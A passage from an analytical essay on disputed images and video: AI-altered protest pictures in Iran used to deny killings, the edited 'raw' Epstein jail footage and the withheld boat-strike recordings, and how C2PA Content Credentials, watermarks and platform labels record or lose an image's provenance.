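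The protests began in late December 2025 among shopkeepers angry about a falling currency and rising prices. The authorities cut off the internet on 8 January for nearly three weeks. Security forces killed thousands of people, most of them on 8 and 9 January. By April, the human rights news agency HRANA had confirmed more than 6,700 deaths and was examining another 11,744 cases, according to *The Real Iranian Women Protesters Trump Made Look Synthetic* (Alimardani, 2026).

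The best-known dispute began before the blackout, with a video of a lone protester who sat down in the middle of a Tehran street and refused to move as security forces approached on motorcycles. Iran International's *Tehran's Tank Man* (2025) reported on the video on 29 December. The New Arab's *Video of protester defying police in Iran goes viral* (2025) reported that by the next day the video had spread widely and viewers were comparing the protester to the man who stood in front of tanks near Tiananmen Square in 1989.

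Alimardani traced the picture's history in *An Internet Blackout Hides A Regime's Excesses*, a radio interview with On the Media. Someone had filmed the scene from a tall building with the camera zoomed in, so a still from the video was blurred. Someone later ran the still through a generative AI editing tool. Such tools invent plausible detail where the camera captured none, and this one merged two members of the security forces into one. The Israeli state's Persian-language account then shared the edited version.

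Defenders of the Iranian government could now argue, with some truth, that AI had altered the picture and that an enemy state was promoting it. According to Alimardani, the story became that the whole episode was an Israeli conspiracy. Neither argument discredited the original video, which was already public for anyone to compare. The conspiracy claim is also hard to reconcile with the prison sentence given to Masud Piyahu, the man who filmed the video. In June 2026 he announced that he would start a ten-year term the next day. "I never denied that I filmed that scene," he said, according to RFE/RL's *Iranian Man 'Going To Prison' For Filming Tehran's Tiananmen Moment*. His lawyers said he had posted the video on a private account and that other people had spread it.

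Much the same happened with a protest in Hamadan. The fact-checking site Misbar (2026) examined a picture from an Israeli Foreign Ministry account and found that the officers in the background had distorted faces and that the lettering on their vests was gibberish, different on each one. Misbar traced the picture to a genuine video that Farzad Seifikaran, a BBC Persian reporter, had shared on 31 December. Al Bawaba's *Israel uses AI propaganda to fuel protests in Iran* reports that critics of what appears to be the same picture thought the lettering was Hebrew, so a software error was taken as a sign of foreign involvement. Misbar published its explanation quickly, by 3 January, but people could make the accusation after only a glance at the vests.

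Iranian officials had already laid the basis for these arguments by presenting the protests as a CIA and Mossad operation. Iran International, an outlet opposed to the government, describes in *How Tehran whitewashes its crimes abroad* how officials used real foreign messages as support. On 29 December, a Persian-language account widely linked to Mossad, Israel's intelligence service, had urged Iranians to "come out to the streets together". Alimardani told On the Media that the authorities were forcing jailed protesters to confess to working for Israel.

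A fabricated picture can discredit a genuine one without being a copy of it. An image of hundreds of bodies piled up in a Tehran morgue spread widely before people discovered it was AI-generated. Government supporters then used it to cast doubt on a real photograph from the same morgue, Kahrizak, which shows a young woman mourning among the dead. France 24's *How AI-generated images are being used to deny the massacre of protesters* (2026) explains how its reporters established that the photograph was real. They verified two videos from the morgue's courtyard, and both showed the same brown-and-beige wall as the photograph. A satellite image from the company Vantor showed a white building that also appears behind the woman. From this they worked out that she had been standing in front of the entrance to a large building with a red roof. Other footage, from different angles, showed many bodies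 on the ground.

This careful work answers the charge completely, but it took several recordings, a commercial satellite image and a team of specialists. The blackout made such material scarce. Al-Monitor (2026) reported that AI creators were filling the gap, and that government supporters were sharing synthetic videos of large pro-government rallies. Alimardani received photographs of blood on pavements in Shiraz that showed only the ground, because the photographers could not risk being seen holding up a phone. Someone in Tehran who had no pictures told her how cleaning crews had washed blood from the streets. Full Fact's *Fake image of people cleaning blood off street in Iran shared online* later concluded that a picture of such a scene was very likely made with AI. Debunking that image is correct, but it may leave readers with the false impression that nobody washed blood off a street.

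Alimardani suspects that some of the confusion was deliberate. On 30 December an account claiming to belong to the Mojahedin-e-Khalq, an exiled opposition group, posted protest footage that seemed to have been dubbed with chants for the former monarchy. The account presented the dubbing as proof that royalists were faking their support, and pro-government accounts soon repeated the charge. Alimardani could find no earlier copy of the dubbed version. She concluded that the account had made the fake to expose it, and that it was a government operation posing as an opposition one. The order of the posts supports the first conclusion fairly well. The second rests on the government's record of using such accounts, which does not show who ran this one. Other videos confirm that many protesters did chant for the former crown prince.

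In most of these disputes, government supporters rather than named officials made the accusations. Global Voices' *Iran's internet blackout as media event* (2026) describes how they dismissed videos as fake, old or AI-generated and demanded impossible proof of each killing, while accepting official denials without question. For example, *Fake deaths and celebs* (Qarehgozlou, 2026) describes fabricated images and false claims of deaths as a disinformation campaign by the instigators of "deadly riots".

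By April, state bodies were making such arguments under their own names. On 21 April Trump posted a collage of eight women and asked Iran's leaders to release them. The collage came from an activist who claimed that Iran was about to hang them all. The photographs showed real women, but someone had retouched them, in Alimardani's judgment with AI, to smooth the skin and add black backgrounds. Iran's judiciary called the post "fake news" the same day. It said that some of the women were already free and that the rest faced prison at most.

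The judiciary was right that eight executions were not imminent, but wrong about the penalties. A revolutionary court had sentenced one of the eight, Bita Hemmati, to death days before, and another, Mahboubeh Shabani, faced a capital charge for carrying wounded protesters on her motorcycle. The judiciary's reply, as Alimardani quotes it, relied on Trump's exaggeration and did not mention the retouching. The Iranian embassy in South Africa instead exploited how the images looked. It posted a grid of eight AI-generated women, joked that Iran would execute them the next day, and thanked ChatGPT. The joke depended on readers treating a retouched portrait of a real prisoner as equivalent to a picture of an invented person.

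Iranian officials have also had a real image dismissed as fake. On 28 February 2026, American strikes hit a primary school in Minab. Iranian authorities reported about 170 dead, at least 110 of them pupils. When the foreign minister posted a photograph of rows of small, newly dug graves, some opposition accounts abroad called it AI-generated. *Generative AI and Atrocity Denial in War* (Alimardani and Rigot, 2026) reports that later checks confirmed the photograph was authentic. The government's own side had made the accusation easier to believe, because an AI-generated picture of a backpack was also circulating as evidence of the bombing. Alimardani told PolitiFact that the regime had "illustrated real deaths with fabricated imagery", and that people who denied the bombing were now using the exposure of those fakes to support their denial.

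### What a specific denial exposes

An official who identifies a specific file as fake gives other people something to investigate. Trump said that one video was fake because certain windows do not open, so reporters could ask his staff about the contractor and Farid could measure the shadows. A specific denial is therefore risky, but officials who are confident of their facts have good reason to accept the risk. Macron avoided that risk. Reporters can still create it by asking which image the official means, how the official knows, and whether other recordings show the same event. A refusal to say which image is informative, at least after the official's staff have had a few days to look.

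An official can be right that a specific video is fake and still be dishonest about the wider subject. In 2026 Iran International shared a video that supposedly showed guards moving political prisoners to a military base to serve as human shields. Iran's judiciary formally stated that the video was fabricated. Alimardani agrees that AI had generated it, and Iran International quietly removed it. The judiciary then dismissed documentation of prison abuses in general as enemy psychological operations. That dismissal covered the testimony of prisoners and their families, and exposing one fake video does not weaken that testimony.

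A denial that starts from a real alteration is harder to answer than either president's, because the reply has to begin with a concession. Anyone defending the photograph of the Tehran protester must admit that AI altered the popular version, explain how sharpening a photograph differs from inventing one, and produce the original. Alimardani warns that this distinction is getting harder to draw, since ordinary photo editors now include AI retouching and more authentic pictures carry some trace of it. Detection tools can make matters worse. In March, *How AI Content Detection is Being Weaponized in the Iran War* (anlen and Alimardani, 2026) illustrated the problem with an image that purported to be a heatmap analysis of a photograph taken in Iran. A critic can present such a graphic as science to people who cannot judge it.

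Provenance records would have affected each of these disputes differently. A signature made when the window video was captured would have contradicted the president. No record could have tested Macron's claim until he chose an image. For the edited still from Tehran, a record that listed only an AI tool would have confirmed what the government's supporters claimed. A record would have helped the protester only if it also linked to the unedited video and viewers followed the link. Piyahu would have needed a way to sign that video without identifying himself to the people who later imprisoned him.

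## Official footage that outsiders could not check: the Epstein jail video and the boat strikes

The unedited video of the Tehran protester was public, so anyone could compare it with the sharpened still. In two American disputes that began in 2025, the government held the only complete recordings. The Justice Department and the FBI published what they called raw surveillance video from the jail where the financier Jeffrey Epstein died, but the file turned out to be an edited screen recording. The military published short clips of its strikes on boats in the Caribbean and the eastern Pacific but withheld the full footage. Nobody has shown that officials fabricated a picture in either case.

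### The "raw" jail video

Epstein was awaiting trial on sex trafficking charges when an officer found him dead at the Metropolitan Correctional Center in Manhattan on the morning of 10 August 2019. New York's medical examiner ruled the death a suicide. Many people suspected murder, and officials cited the surveillance video in response. William Barr, then attorney general, said he had reviewed it himself and that nobody had entered the area. In May 2025 the FBI's deputy director, Dan Bongino, promised to release the original "so you don't think there are any shenanigans".

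The video released in July ran for nearly eleven hours, from 7:40 pm to 6:40 am. The technology magazine WIRED gave the file to two independent forensics experts, who used a software tool to read two kinds of metadata, according to PetaPixel's *Metadata Reveals Epstein Security Video Was Edited, Wired Finds* (2025). One was EXIF, which cameras commonly use for dates and settings, and the other was XMP, in which editing programs often record their work. Garrett Discovery, a forensics firm that made its own analysis, distinguishes such embedded data from the file dates that a computer's operating system displays. Embedded data can survive a transfer, so the experts could still read it after the department posted the video on its website.

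They found traces of Adobe Premiere Pro, a professional editing program that can leave a list of source clips and editing actions in the files it exports. The Independent reported that someone had assembled the video from at least two clips and saved it at least four times in 23 minutes on 23 May. Further metadata showed that the editing session lasted about three and a half hours. Mehrotra then reported in *The FBI's Jeffrey Epstein Prison Video Had Nearly 3 Minutes Cut Out* that one source clip was 2 minutes and 53 seconds longer than the portion used in the published video. The cut began exactly where the on-screen clock jumped forward.

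CBS News consulted other experts, who found evidence in the picture itself. A cursor and a menu appear on the screen, and the frame's proportions change slightly at midnight. Jim Stafford, a video forensics expert, said the file was probably a "screen capture, not an actual export" from the jail's recorder. These signs would have remained even if someone had deleted or rewritten the metadata before publication. As with the golden eagle picture, the metadata was believable mainly because the publishers had no reason to forge evidence against themselves, and it would have deserved far less trust if it had supported their account.

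The findings showed that the footage was not "raw", but they did not show that anyone had hidden anything. WIRED itself wrote, in a passage quoted by The Western Journal, that the metadata "does not prove deceptive manipulation" and that someone might have just joined two clips for release. A cut would leave the same trace whether it removed empty seconds or an intruder. The Daily Beast reported that a forensics expert considered the file unfit for use in court. It is sensible to reject evidence when nobody can document how it was handled, but that is not a sign that the evidence was forged.

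### The missing minute

The clock in the jail footage jumps from 11:58:58 pm to midnight. On 8 July the attorney general, Pam Bondi, blamed the jail's old equipment. "Every night is reset, so every night should have that same missing minute," she said, and she promised to look for footage from other nights. The Bureau of Prisons told CBS News it could confirm her statement. A senior government source told the same reporters that she was wrong, and that the FBI, the bureau and the Justice Department's inspector general all had copies without a gap. Recordings from two other nearby cameras could have helped test her explanation, but the government had not released them.

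The House Oversight Committee published a longer version on 2 September 2025 that included the missing minute. Nothing unusual happens in it, according to CBS News' *What the "missing minute" in the Jeffrey Epstein jail video shows*. A man, probably a worker at the end of his shift, leaves the guard desk and walks towards the exit.

Bondi's explanation was therefore wrong, and so was the suspicion that the gap hid an intruder. But the committee's version was harder to authenticate than the FBI's. It had no metadata, a much lower resolution and four frames per second, compared with about thirty in the FBI's. Experts thought the way it was exported might explain these differences. The FBI file's higher resolution and frame rate also don't prove that it shows more detail or smoother motion, because a screen recorder can save low-resolution, choppy video at a higher resolution and frame rate.

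CBS News' *Mystery of the missing minute from Epstein jail video solved* describes internal documents, made public in 2026, that show how the July video was made. In June 2024 an FBI agent obtained permission to destroy the master recording, which the agent described as "no longer pertinent" to the case. The bureau's rules required the case file to stay open as long as the bureau kept the recording. When the department decided to publish the video a year later, staff had to use another copy, stored as two files on a digital recorder. On 21 May 2025 an agent played the files and recorded the screen, but could not capture 62 seconds between them.

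A specialist then converted the recordings into a format that Premiere could open, joined them and adjusted the proportions of the frame "to create a more natural appearance". The specialist also trimmed what an FBI section chief called "padding", spare recording time at the end of a screen capture. This would account for the 2 minutes and 53 seconds that WIRED reported had been cut. Bondi's explanation that the system reset every night seems to have come from the same office. A video specialist had guessed that the old system lost time while writing files before midnight, but could not test this.

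The section chief's account is plausible, though it comes from the FBI itself. WIRED had pointed out that an extra 2 minutes and 53 seconds would carry the longer clip past midnight, so it should overlap with the second one. There is no conflict if the padding showed only a player that had stopped. The padding matters little now, because anyone who accepts the committee's version can see what happened before midnight. The section chief had written this account by July 2025. If the FBI had published it then, with the admission that it had destroyed the master, the bureau would have looked careless, but WIRED's discoveries would have confirmed its account instead of contradicting it.

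### A staircase outside the frame

The argument over the missing minute drew attention away from a larger problem, the camera's limited view. The FBI had said that the footage would have captured anyone who entered Epstein's tier from the common area. CBS News compared the video with diagrams in the inspector general's 2023 report and found that the staircase to the tier is almost entirely out of view. Epstein walks towards the staircase at 7:49 pm but is never seen on it. Stafford called the claim that nobody could reach the stairs unseen "false", and four other experts agreed.

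The footage also led to a dispute over something orange that moves up the small visible part of the staircase at about 10:40 pm. The inspector general concluded that it was an officer carrying linen or inmate clothing. Conor McCourt, a retired New York police sergeant and video expert, thought it was more likely a person in an orange uniform. The inspector general's office replied that nothing in the analysis changed its conclusions, and CBS News did not dispute that Epstein had killed himself.

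Even a flawless copy of the original video would have had the same blind spot. The recorder had failed to save most of the footage from cameras with a better view, so the case that nobody went up the stairs depended heavily on the word of two officers. The Justice Department believed both had fallen asleep, though one of them denies it.

### Clips of the boat strikes

On 2 September 2025, the day of the committee's release and his joke about blaming AI, Trump announced that the military had killed 11 people on a boat from Venezuela. He posted a clip, apparently filmed by drones, of a speedboat exploding and burning. He said the crew belonged to Tren de Aragua, a Venezuelan gang, and were carrying drugs. Stewart, Ali and Holland (2025) reported for Reuters that the Pentagon did not specify the type or amount of drugs, or how it had carried out the attack.

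Venezuela's communications minister, Freddy Ñáñez, replied that the video was AI-made. His evidence was an answer from Gemini, Google's chatbot, which compared the explosion to a "simplified, almost cartoonish animation", according to the Trinidad and Tobago Guardian. The answer gave an impression of how the clip looked, but no measurement that others could repeat. Reuters produced better, though still weak, evidence by running the clip through a manipulation detection tool, which found no sign of tampering. Reuters said its verification was continuing.

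The strongest evidence that the strike was real came from Venezuela. Relatives and neighbours in the coastal community of San Juan de Unare told the independent outlet El Pitazo that 11 men had died when their speedboat was destroyed on the way to Trinidad and Tobago, the Trinidad and Tobago Guardian reported. The Venezuelan government contradicted itself. Diosdado Cabello, the interior minister, told state television that the footage appeared to be AI-generated. On 3 September he also condemned the attack as an "illegal massacre", according to Atlas News' *J006-VENEZUELA REACCIONES DIOSDADO CABELLO SOBRE LANCHA* (2025). The next week he said that the Americans had "openly confessed to killing 11 people" and that none of the dead belonged to the gang, according to Baird Maritime's *Venezuelan minister alleges*.

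A government cannot easily accuse another of a massacre while also claiming that the video of it is animated. The clip showed a real explosion but ended too soon to show what happened next.

### The second strike

The clip shows one explosion, and Trump said that a single missile had destroyed the boat, PBS News Hour recalled in December. That month the White House confirmed a second strike, which The Intercept had reported in September. On 4 December Admiral Frank Bradley, who had ordered the second strike, and General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, showed the unedited recording to a small group of lawmakers. Until then, the edited clip was the only video of the attack that lawmakers had seen, according to The Intercept's *Video of U.S. Military Killing Boat Strike Survivors Is Horrifying, Lawmakers Reveal* (2025).

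Two people familiar with the recording described it in Reuters' *Video shows final, confused moments of survivors of U.S. boat strike* (2025). A munition bursts above the boat. When the smoke clears, two shirtless, unarmed men are clinging to a severed piece of the bow. They try for about an hour to turn it over, and then three more munitions hit the wreckage. But sources told The Intercept (2025) that the men had held on for roughly 45 minutes, and an official gave PBS News Hour a range of 30 to 60 minutes.

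Lawmakers who watched the same recording disagreed about what it showed. Tom Cotton, a Republican senator, said he saw two men trying to right a boat full of drugs "so they could stay in the fight", while Jim Himes, a Democratic congressman, said he saw the military "attacking shipwrecked sailors". The difference matters because the Pentagon's manual forbids attacks on shipwrecked people who have stopped fighting and are not trying to escape. Both survivors waved their arms, according to CBS News' *Survivors of Sept. 2 boat strike were waving before second attack*, and one source thought they could have been calling for help or trying to ward off another strike.

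Officials justified the second attack by saying that the boat remained seaworthy, that the men still had drugs and communications equipment, and that a rescue boat was approaching. A lawmaker familiar with the recording contradicted much of this in The Washington Post's *Video shows second strike hit before survivors could flip narco-boat, lawmakers say*, saying that there was no radio and that the men were holding on to a small part of the keel. If members of the public were allowed to watch the recording, they could judge whether it showed a boat or wreckage, but they could not see whether there was cocaine inside. Reuters reported that Bradley had inferred there was cocaine inside because the wreckage still floated.

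Trump first said he would have "no problem" with releasing the recording and then backed away, according to Axios' *Public won't see Venezuela second strike video* (2025). On 16 December the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, ruled it out, citing long-standing policy against giving the public a "top-secret, full, unedited video", though he agreed to show it to the two armed services committees (Mediaite, *Hegseth Says ‘Of Course’ He Won’t Release Full Video of Strike*). A full recording might reveal what a military camera can see or how long an aircraft can stay over a target. But Trump had posted part of the footage within hours of the attack, so secrecy could justify withholding the rest only if it revealed something more sensitive.

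Both the strike videos and the demands for the original footage continued in 2026. Toropin (2026), in *US strike on an alleged drug boat kills 2, leaves 6 survivors*, described a black-and-white video from June in which a projectile hits a speeding boat and sets it on fire. The military gave no evidence that the boat had carried drugs. That month the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a bill that would cut Hegseth's travel budget by 75 per cent until it received several overdue documents and the unedited strike footage, according to Stassis (2026), in *Senate eyes Hegseth travel cuts without probes into Iran school bombing*.

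Even the full set of recordings could not establish who the dead were. In August 2026 a Pentagon report claimed that the campaign had killed no civilians, according to Turse's *Total Whitewash* (2026). The ACLU press release *Court Rejects Bulk of Trump Administration's Rationale for Keeping Boat Strikes Memo* (2026) calls the victims civilians and puts the death toll at 234 by the end of September. The disagreement is partly legal, because the administration says it is at war with drug cartels and many experts deny that any such war exists. It is also about facts that a camera high above a boat does not record. The family of Alejandro Carranza, a Colombian, told the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights that he was a fisherman and was killed in a strike on 15 September 2025.

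In *Smith Statement on One Year of SOUTHCOM Boat Strikes* (House Armed Services Committee Democrats, 2026), Adam Smith, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that neither Congress nor the public had seen evidence to justify treating the boats as military targets. In November, when he was about to become chairman, he promised to investigate the campaign and question the officials who had made the decisions, according to Raw Story's *‘Ugly fight’ looms as Dems vow to rip open Hegseth’s deadly secret* (2026). He expected the administration to resist.

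### What a signed original would have changed

If the jail's recorder had digitally signed its video in 2019, any exact copy would have passed a signature check, and losing the FBI's master would have mattered much less. The screen recording would have failed the check, because recording a screen creates new data that the recorder never signed. Reporters could have shown within minutes that the July file was not raw, without interpreting the traces Premiere left in it. A signed list of edits could also have recorded the join and the trim, but someone would still have had to watch the trimmed seconds to learn whether anything happened in them.

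The committee's version would have gained the most if the recorder had signed it. This version resolved the question people were asking, but it came without metadata, so viewers had to trust that the committee had received a faithful copy. A valid signature would have removed most of that doubt, though it would not have resolved the questions about the staircase.

A signature from the aircraft's camera would have answered Ñáñez about the boat strikes, but only for people willing to trust a key that the US military controls. Venezuela's government was unlikely to trust it. The testimony of the men's families was more persuasive because they had no interest in helping Washington. A signed history might have been more useful for showing that Trump's clip came from a longer recording. Reporters could then have asked about the rest of the footage on the first day, unless the White House had left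 the history out.

Signatures could have helped the lawmakers more than the public. In December the lawmakers had to trust the military's claim that the recording they watched was complete. If the camera had signed its footage continuously, and the military had given the committees a fingerprint of the whole file soon after the attack, committee staff could have checked that nobody had shortened or altered it over the next three months. This check would not have required releasing the footage to the public.

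Outsiders can sometimes examine secret material without its being published. On 30 September 2026 a federal judge ordered the government to hand over the secret legal opinion behind the boat strikes, so that he could decide in private whether the public should see it. A judge or a committee with the power to compel evidence could examine the recordings in the same way. To find out who was on the boats, they would also need the intelligence that led to each attack, and testimony from the families and any survivors.

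## How Content Credentials record where an image came from

Content Credentials are the main system for making and checking the kind of signature that the Epstein jail video lacked, and they work for photographs, video, sound and documents. The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025) reports that six companies, including Adobe, Microsoft and the BBC, began developing them in 2021. The specification had reached version 2.4 by July 2026, when C2PA's *Content Credentials Deployment Guidance* (2026) appeared. The system is voluntary, so camera makers choose whether to build it in, photographers whether to switch it on, editors whether to keep the record, and platforms whether to show it.

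A hypothetical case, similar to Nekima Levy Armstrong's, can show what the record contains at each stage. A newspaper photographer takes a picture of a woman looking calm as agents lead her out of a building. The newspaper crops the picture and publishes it. Someone in a government press office downloads it, uses an AI tool to add tears, takes a screenshot of the result and posts the screenshot on social media.

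### What the camera signs

When the photographer presses the shutter, the camera writes a set of statements about the picture, which C2PA calls assertions. In 2025 the specification had 20 standard kinds and let companies add their own, but only two were compulsory (C2PA, 2025). One is a list of actions. According to C2PA's implementation guidance, it must state whether the device or program created the file or opened an existing one, and a newly created picture also needs a code for its source, such as an AI model. The other ties the record to this particular file with a hash. In the specification's example, the camera also adds assertions containing a thumbnail of the picture and details about the camera.

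A hash is a short number that software computes from a file's data. SHA-256, a common method, produces a 256-bit hash for a file of any size. The same data always produce the same hash, but changing a single pixel produces a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file that matches a given hash, and random guessing would take about 2²⁵⁶ attempts. The camera leaves the manifest's space out of the calculation because it has not yet written that part of the file.

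The camera then computes a hash of each assertion and lists the hashes in a summary called the claim, which it signs with a secret key. The assertions, claim and signature together form the manifest, which the camera normally stores inside the image file. Signing the claim also protects the assertions, because the claim contains their hashes. If a forger changes the camera model in an assertion, that assertion's hash no longer matches the one in the claim. If the forger then updates the claim to match, the signature is no longer valid, and making a new one requires the secret key.

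A certificate is a small file in which a certificate authority, a company that checks applicants, confirms that the key belongs to a named signer. Web browsers use the same type of certificate to check that they have reached the right site. With Content Credentials, the named signer is usually a product or its maker, because the trust list covers authorities that issue certificates to hardware and software. The signature on the arrest picture would therefore identify the make of camera, but not the person holding it. When The Washington Post made a video with OpenAI's Sora, the record read "Issued by OpenAI", although a journalist had requested the clip. A photographer can add a name as another assertion, but the camera's signature shows only that the name was in the record when the camera signed it.

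An outside time-stamping service then signs a hash from the manifest along with the current time. This timestamp proves that the picture and its manifest existed by then, but not when the photographer took the picture, since anyone can get a new timestamp for an old file and the camera's owner can set the clock that records the capture time. An offline camera can get the timestamp later if its certificate has not expired. The timestamp also keeps the manifest usable for years, because it shows that the camera signed while the certificate was valid. For the same reason, C2PA recommends including a statement from the certificate authority that it had not revoked the certificate, as it might if someone stole the key.

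The newspaper's picture editor now has the strongest record this photograph will ever have. It can show that nobody has changed the file since a camera of that make signed it, and that the file existed by a certain minute that afternoon. It cannot show who the woman is, whether the people holding her are agents, or whether actors staged the scene. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) points out that a valid record also cannot reveal events in the file's history that nobody recorded.

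### How a checker tests the record

The editor can upload the file to a free public checking site or use her own software. The checker verifies the signature with the public key in the certificate, then looks for the certificate's issuer on the trust list. It confirms that the certificate had not expired or been revoked when the camera signed the file. It also recomputes the hashes of each assertion and of the picture, and compares them with the values in the manifest. C2PA's guidance uses three main terms for the outcome, and a fourth for a file that fails a test.

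| Result | What the checker found | What it could mean for the arrest picture |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted | The record and picture are intact, and the certificate's issuer is on the trust list | The file is exactly what a listed product signed, whether that was a camera exposure or an AI edit |
| Valid | The record and picture are intact, but the issuer may not be on the list | A newspaper signed with its own certificate, or a forger made one with the newspaper's name on it |
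| Invalid | At least one test failed | Somebody altered the face, or ordinary software resized the picture and left the old record in place |
| No Content Credentials found | The file contains no manifest | The camera never made one, or somebody or some program removed it |

"Trusted," the best result, refers to the issuer of the certificate, but a viewer could easily think it describes the picture. According to Young and colleagues, trust in the content depends on how much the viewer trusts the signer.

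A "valid" result alone offers little protection against a forger, because anyone can create a certificate in a famous name and use it to make a signature that passes the mathematical check. A viewer can tell this certificate from a real one only by checking the trust list.

The guidance also advises people to treat content with missing or invalid credentials cautiously. That is sensible for a picture desk that expects signed files from its own photographers, but members of the public who followed it would suspect most genuine photographs, because most cameras and phones in use have never signed an image. OpenAI is more careful with the public checking tool it launched in May 2026. If the tool finds neither Content Credentials nor a watermark, it gives no firm conclusion about whether OpenAI's products made the image.

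### The trust list and the two security levels

C2PA established an official trust list with version 2.0 of its specification in January 2024. For some time its staff and members kept an unofficial list internally. Since June 2025 a conformance programme has controlled entry. It assesses products that write manifests, products that check them, and the certificate authorities. Applicants sign a legal agreement and submit diagrams and documents describing, among other things, how the product generates and stores its keys, according to *C2PA conformance program*, a developer page from the Content Authenticity Initiative, the Adobe-led group that promotes the standard. Listed authorities can then issue signing certificates to the products that pass.

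By 14 May 2026, 54 products from 31 companies had passed the programme. More than 120 other companies had expressed interest, and C2PA warned buyers of a queue. Companies outside the programme can still write manifests and say they follow the specification. C2PA suggests that buyers ask these companies to show that other companies' tools recognise their manifests.

The programme has two assurance levels, which describe how well a product protects its key and the data it signs. Level 1 has more flexible requirements. Level 2 requires stricter controls, including hardware-backed security, according to *How to Submit to the C2PA Conformance Program* on the site of SSL.com, a certificate vendor. If a program keeps its key in ordinary storage, malicious software might copy the key and let an attacker sign forgeries elsewhere, whereas a secure chip can sign without releasing the key. The levels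 are not tied to any one edition of the specification. C2PA described them in September 2025, three months before it published version 2.3.

The certificate authority writes the level into each certificate, so a court or newspaper examining the arrest picture could find out how well the camera protected its key. A device can receive a lower level than its model can achieve, for example if its software is out of date. Neither level measures whether the device's user is honest. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026) also criticizes the technical assurance itself, and advises against relying on C2PA yet for journalism or legal evidence.

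### Cropping the picture and adding the tears

The newspaper crops the photograph in an editing program that supports the standard. The program checks the camera's manifest, then writes and signs a new one. The new manifest lists the original photograph as its "parent" and records the crop, a hash of the cropped picture, and the result of the check. The camera's manifest also stays in the file.

A reader who opened the cropped file in a checker could see that it came from a camera and that someone had cropped it. The camera's thumbnail would also show what was outside the crop. The same feature could have revealed how the Park Service cropped photos in 2017.

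The reader can check only the newest manifest's hash against the picture, because the camera's hash describes the uncropped file, which the reader does not have. The reader can still verify the camera's signature on its own manifest, but has to trust the editing program's record that this manifest belonged to the picture it opened. Readers no longer have to rely on that record if the newspaper produces the original file, which is a good reason for newsrooms to keep their originals.

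The press officer then opens the cropped picture in an AI tool and adds tears. If the tool supports the standard, it writes a third manifest that names the newspaper's version as its parent and lists an edit with AI among the actions. The standard also allows the prompt to be recorded as an "input", so the record could show what the officer asked for. Anyone who opened this file could compare the earlier thumbnails with the final picture and see that the woman had not been crying. Hany Farid needed both published versions to detect the change in the Levy Armstrong photograph.

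The checker would still report this file as trusted, because a listed product signed it and nobody has changed it since. That result is technically correct, but a viewer who saw only the word "trusted", and not the file's history, would be misled about the woman's face.

The press officer can also avoid leaving such a history. An AI tool that doesn't support the standard may drop the old manifests or leave them in place with a hash that no longer matches. The standard also lets a program redact some assertions from an earlier manifest, perhaps to protect a photographer's location, but the program must declare the redaction. Version 2.3 recommends marking every list of actions as complete or incomplete, but the checker has to trust the signer about that too.

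An office can discard a file's history and then attach a new record to the file. Young and colleagues point out that a signer can add a manifest to existing media, with the signer's own assertions about its origin. A program that records its actions accurately would show that it had opened an existing file, and a careful viewer would notice that the history didn't include a camera. C2PA accepts such gaps because, it reasons, people can still trust a file on the basis of its latest signer. If that signer is the office that published a disputed image, the public still has to decide whether to believe the office.

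### The screenshot, and how a watermark can recover the record

The press officer's screenshot contains none of this history because, like the FBI's screen recording, it is a new file that has the visible pixels but not the manifests. A viewer who checks it will find no Content Credentials, just as they would for a photograph from a camera that doesn't create them.

C2PA's remedy is a "durable" Content Credential, which combines the manifest with a watermark or a fingerprint. Before publication, the newspaper's software hides an identifier in the pixels of the cropped picture as a watermark and records this step in the manifest. It then deposits a copy of the manifest, without the picture, in an online repository. Someone who later finds a screenshot can extract the identifier and use it to request the manifest. If there is no watermark, they may be able to find the record of a similar picture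 using a fingerprint computed from the screenshot's content.

In the arrest case, the newspaper's watermark might survive both the added tears and the screenshot, and lead a viewer to the newspaper's manifest. Its thumbnail shows a calm woman, so the viewer could discover the alteration even though the press office had discarded every record. But the manifest describes the newspaper's picture, so its hash will not match the screenshot. Someone who read only "record found, signed by the newspaper's software" would wrongly think that the weeping picture was the newspaper's own.

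Recovery also works only if someone has planned for it. The specification provides no central repository, and the companies that run repositories set their own policies. In 2025, C2PA's members were still discussing how a checker should find the right repository without a central directory. Watermarks can hold only a little data, and C2PA acknowledges that people can sometimes imitate them.

If the tool that added the tears used SynthID, a checker might also detect the watermark in the screenshot, but that would not restore the original, calm face.

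### What survives an upload

If the press officer had posted the AI tool's file itself, with all three manifests in place, the hash would probably still have broken, because social media platforms usually resize and recompress pictures, which changes the data. To keep a working record, the platform would have to check the incoming manifests, add one of its own that declares the resizing, and sign it. Most platforms discard the record instead because that is easier.

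The Washington Post tested whether platforms keep Content Credentials in October 2025, using a single Sora video. Its journalists confirmed that the file contained Content Credentials describing it as AI-made, then posted it on eight platforms with the default settings. All eight removed the record. Only YouTube told viewers that the clip was "altered or synthetic content", and it did so in a description they had to click to read.

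Reading a record and preserving it are different things. A platform can read the manifest as the file arrives, add its own label to the post and then delete the manifest. Andy Parsons of Adobe told the publication Indicator that many platforms read the data for internal purposes without showing them to users. Most tests since then have therefore counted labels:

- In October 2025, Indicator published 516 posts of AI-made images and videos on five platforms, and 169 received a correct label. Pinterest did best, at 55 per cent.
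- In its second audit, in 2026, Indicator posted more than 200 files from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67 per cent, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images.
- On 21 September 2026, Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026), in *Drowning in AI Slop*, uploaded 17 files from ten AI tools. After 24 hours, platforms had labelled 36 of 59 uploads. Instagram labelled 14 of 17, TikTok 10 of 17, YouTube 5 of 8 and X 7 of 17.

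Labelling seems to be improving, and the change at Instagram is large. But the September test used at most one image and one video from each tool, and its mix of tools differed from Indicator's, so the percentages don't reliably measure a trend. Oddly, neither TikTok nor YouTube labelled the files from OpenAI, which carried both Content Credentials and a SynthID watermark, although both platforms say they read C2PA data. Yet YouTube did label a video from the company Luma that had only a visible watermark, perhaps because of an internal detection system that it mentions in its policies but doesn't describe.

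Rijsbosch and colleagues also downloaded their posts where the platforms allowed it. Most of the original signals were gone from the files, except those that OpenAI's and Google's own checking tools could still detect. TikTok consistently wrote its AI label into the downloaded file, including as a Content Credential, and some YouTube downloads also contained C2PA data. Such a label on the weeping picture would show later viewers that someone had used AI, but not what the woman had looked like before. They could no longer compare the picture with the camera's thumbnail, because the thumbnail would have been lost with the original manifests.

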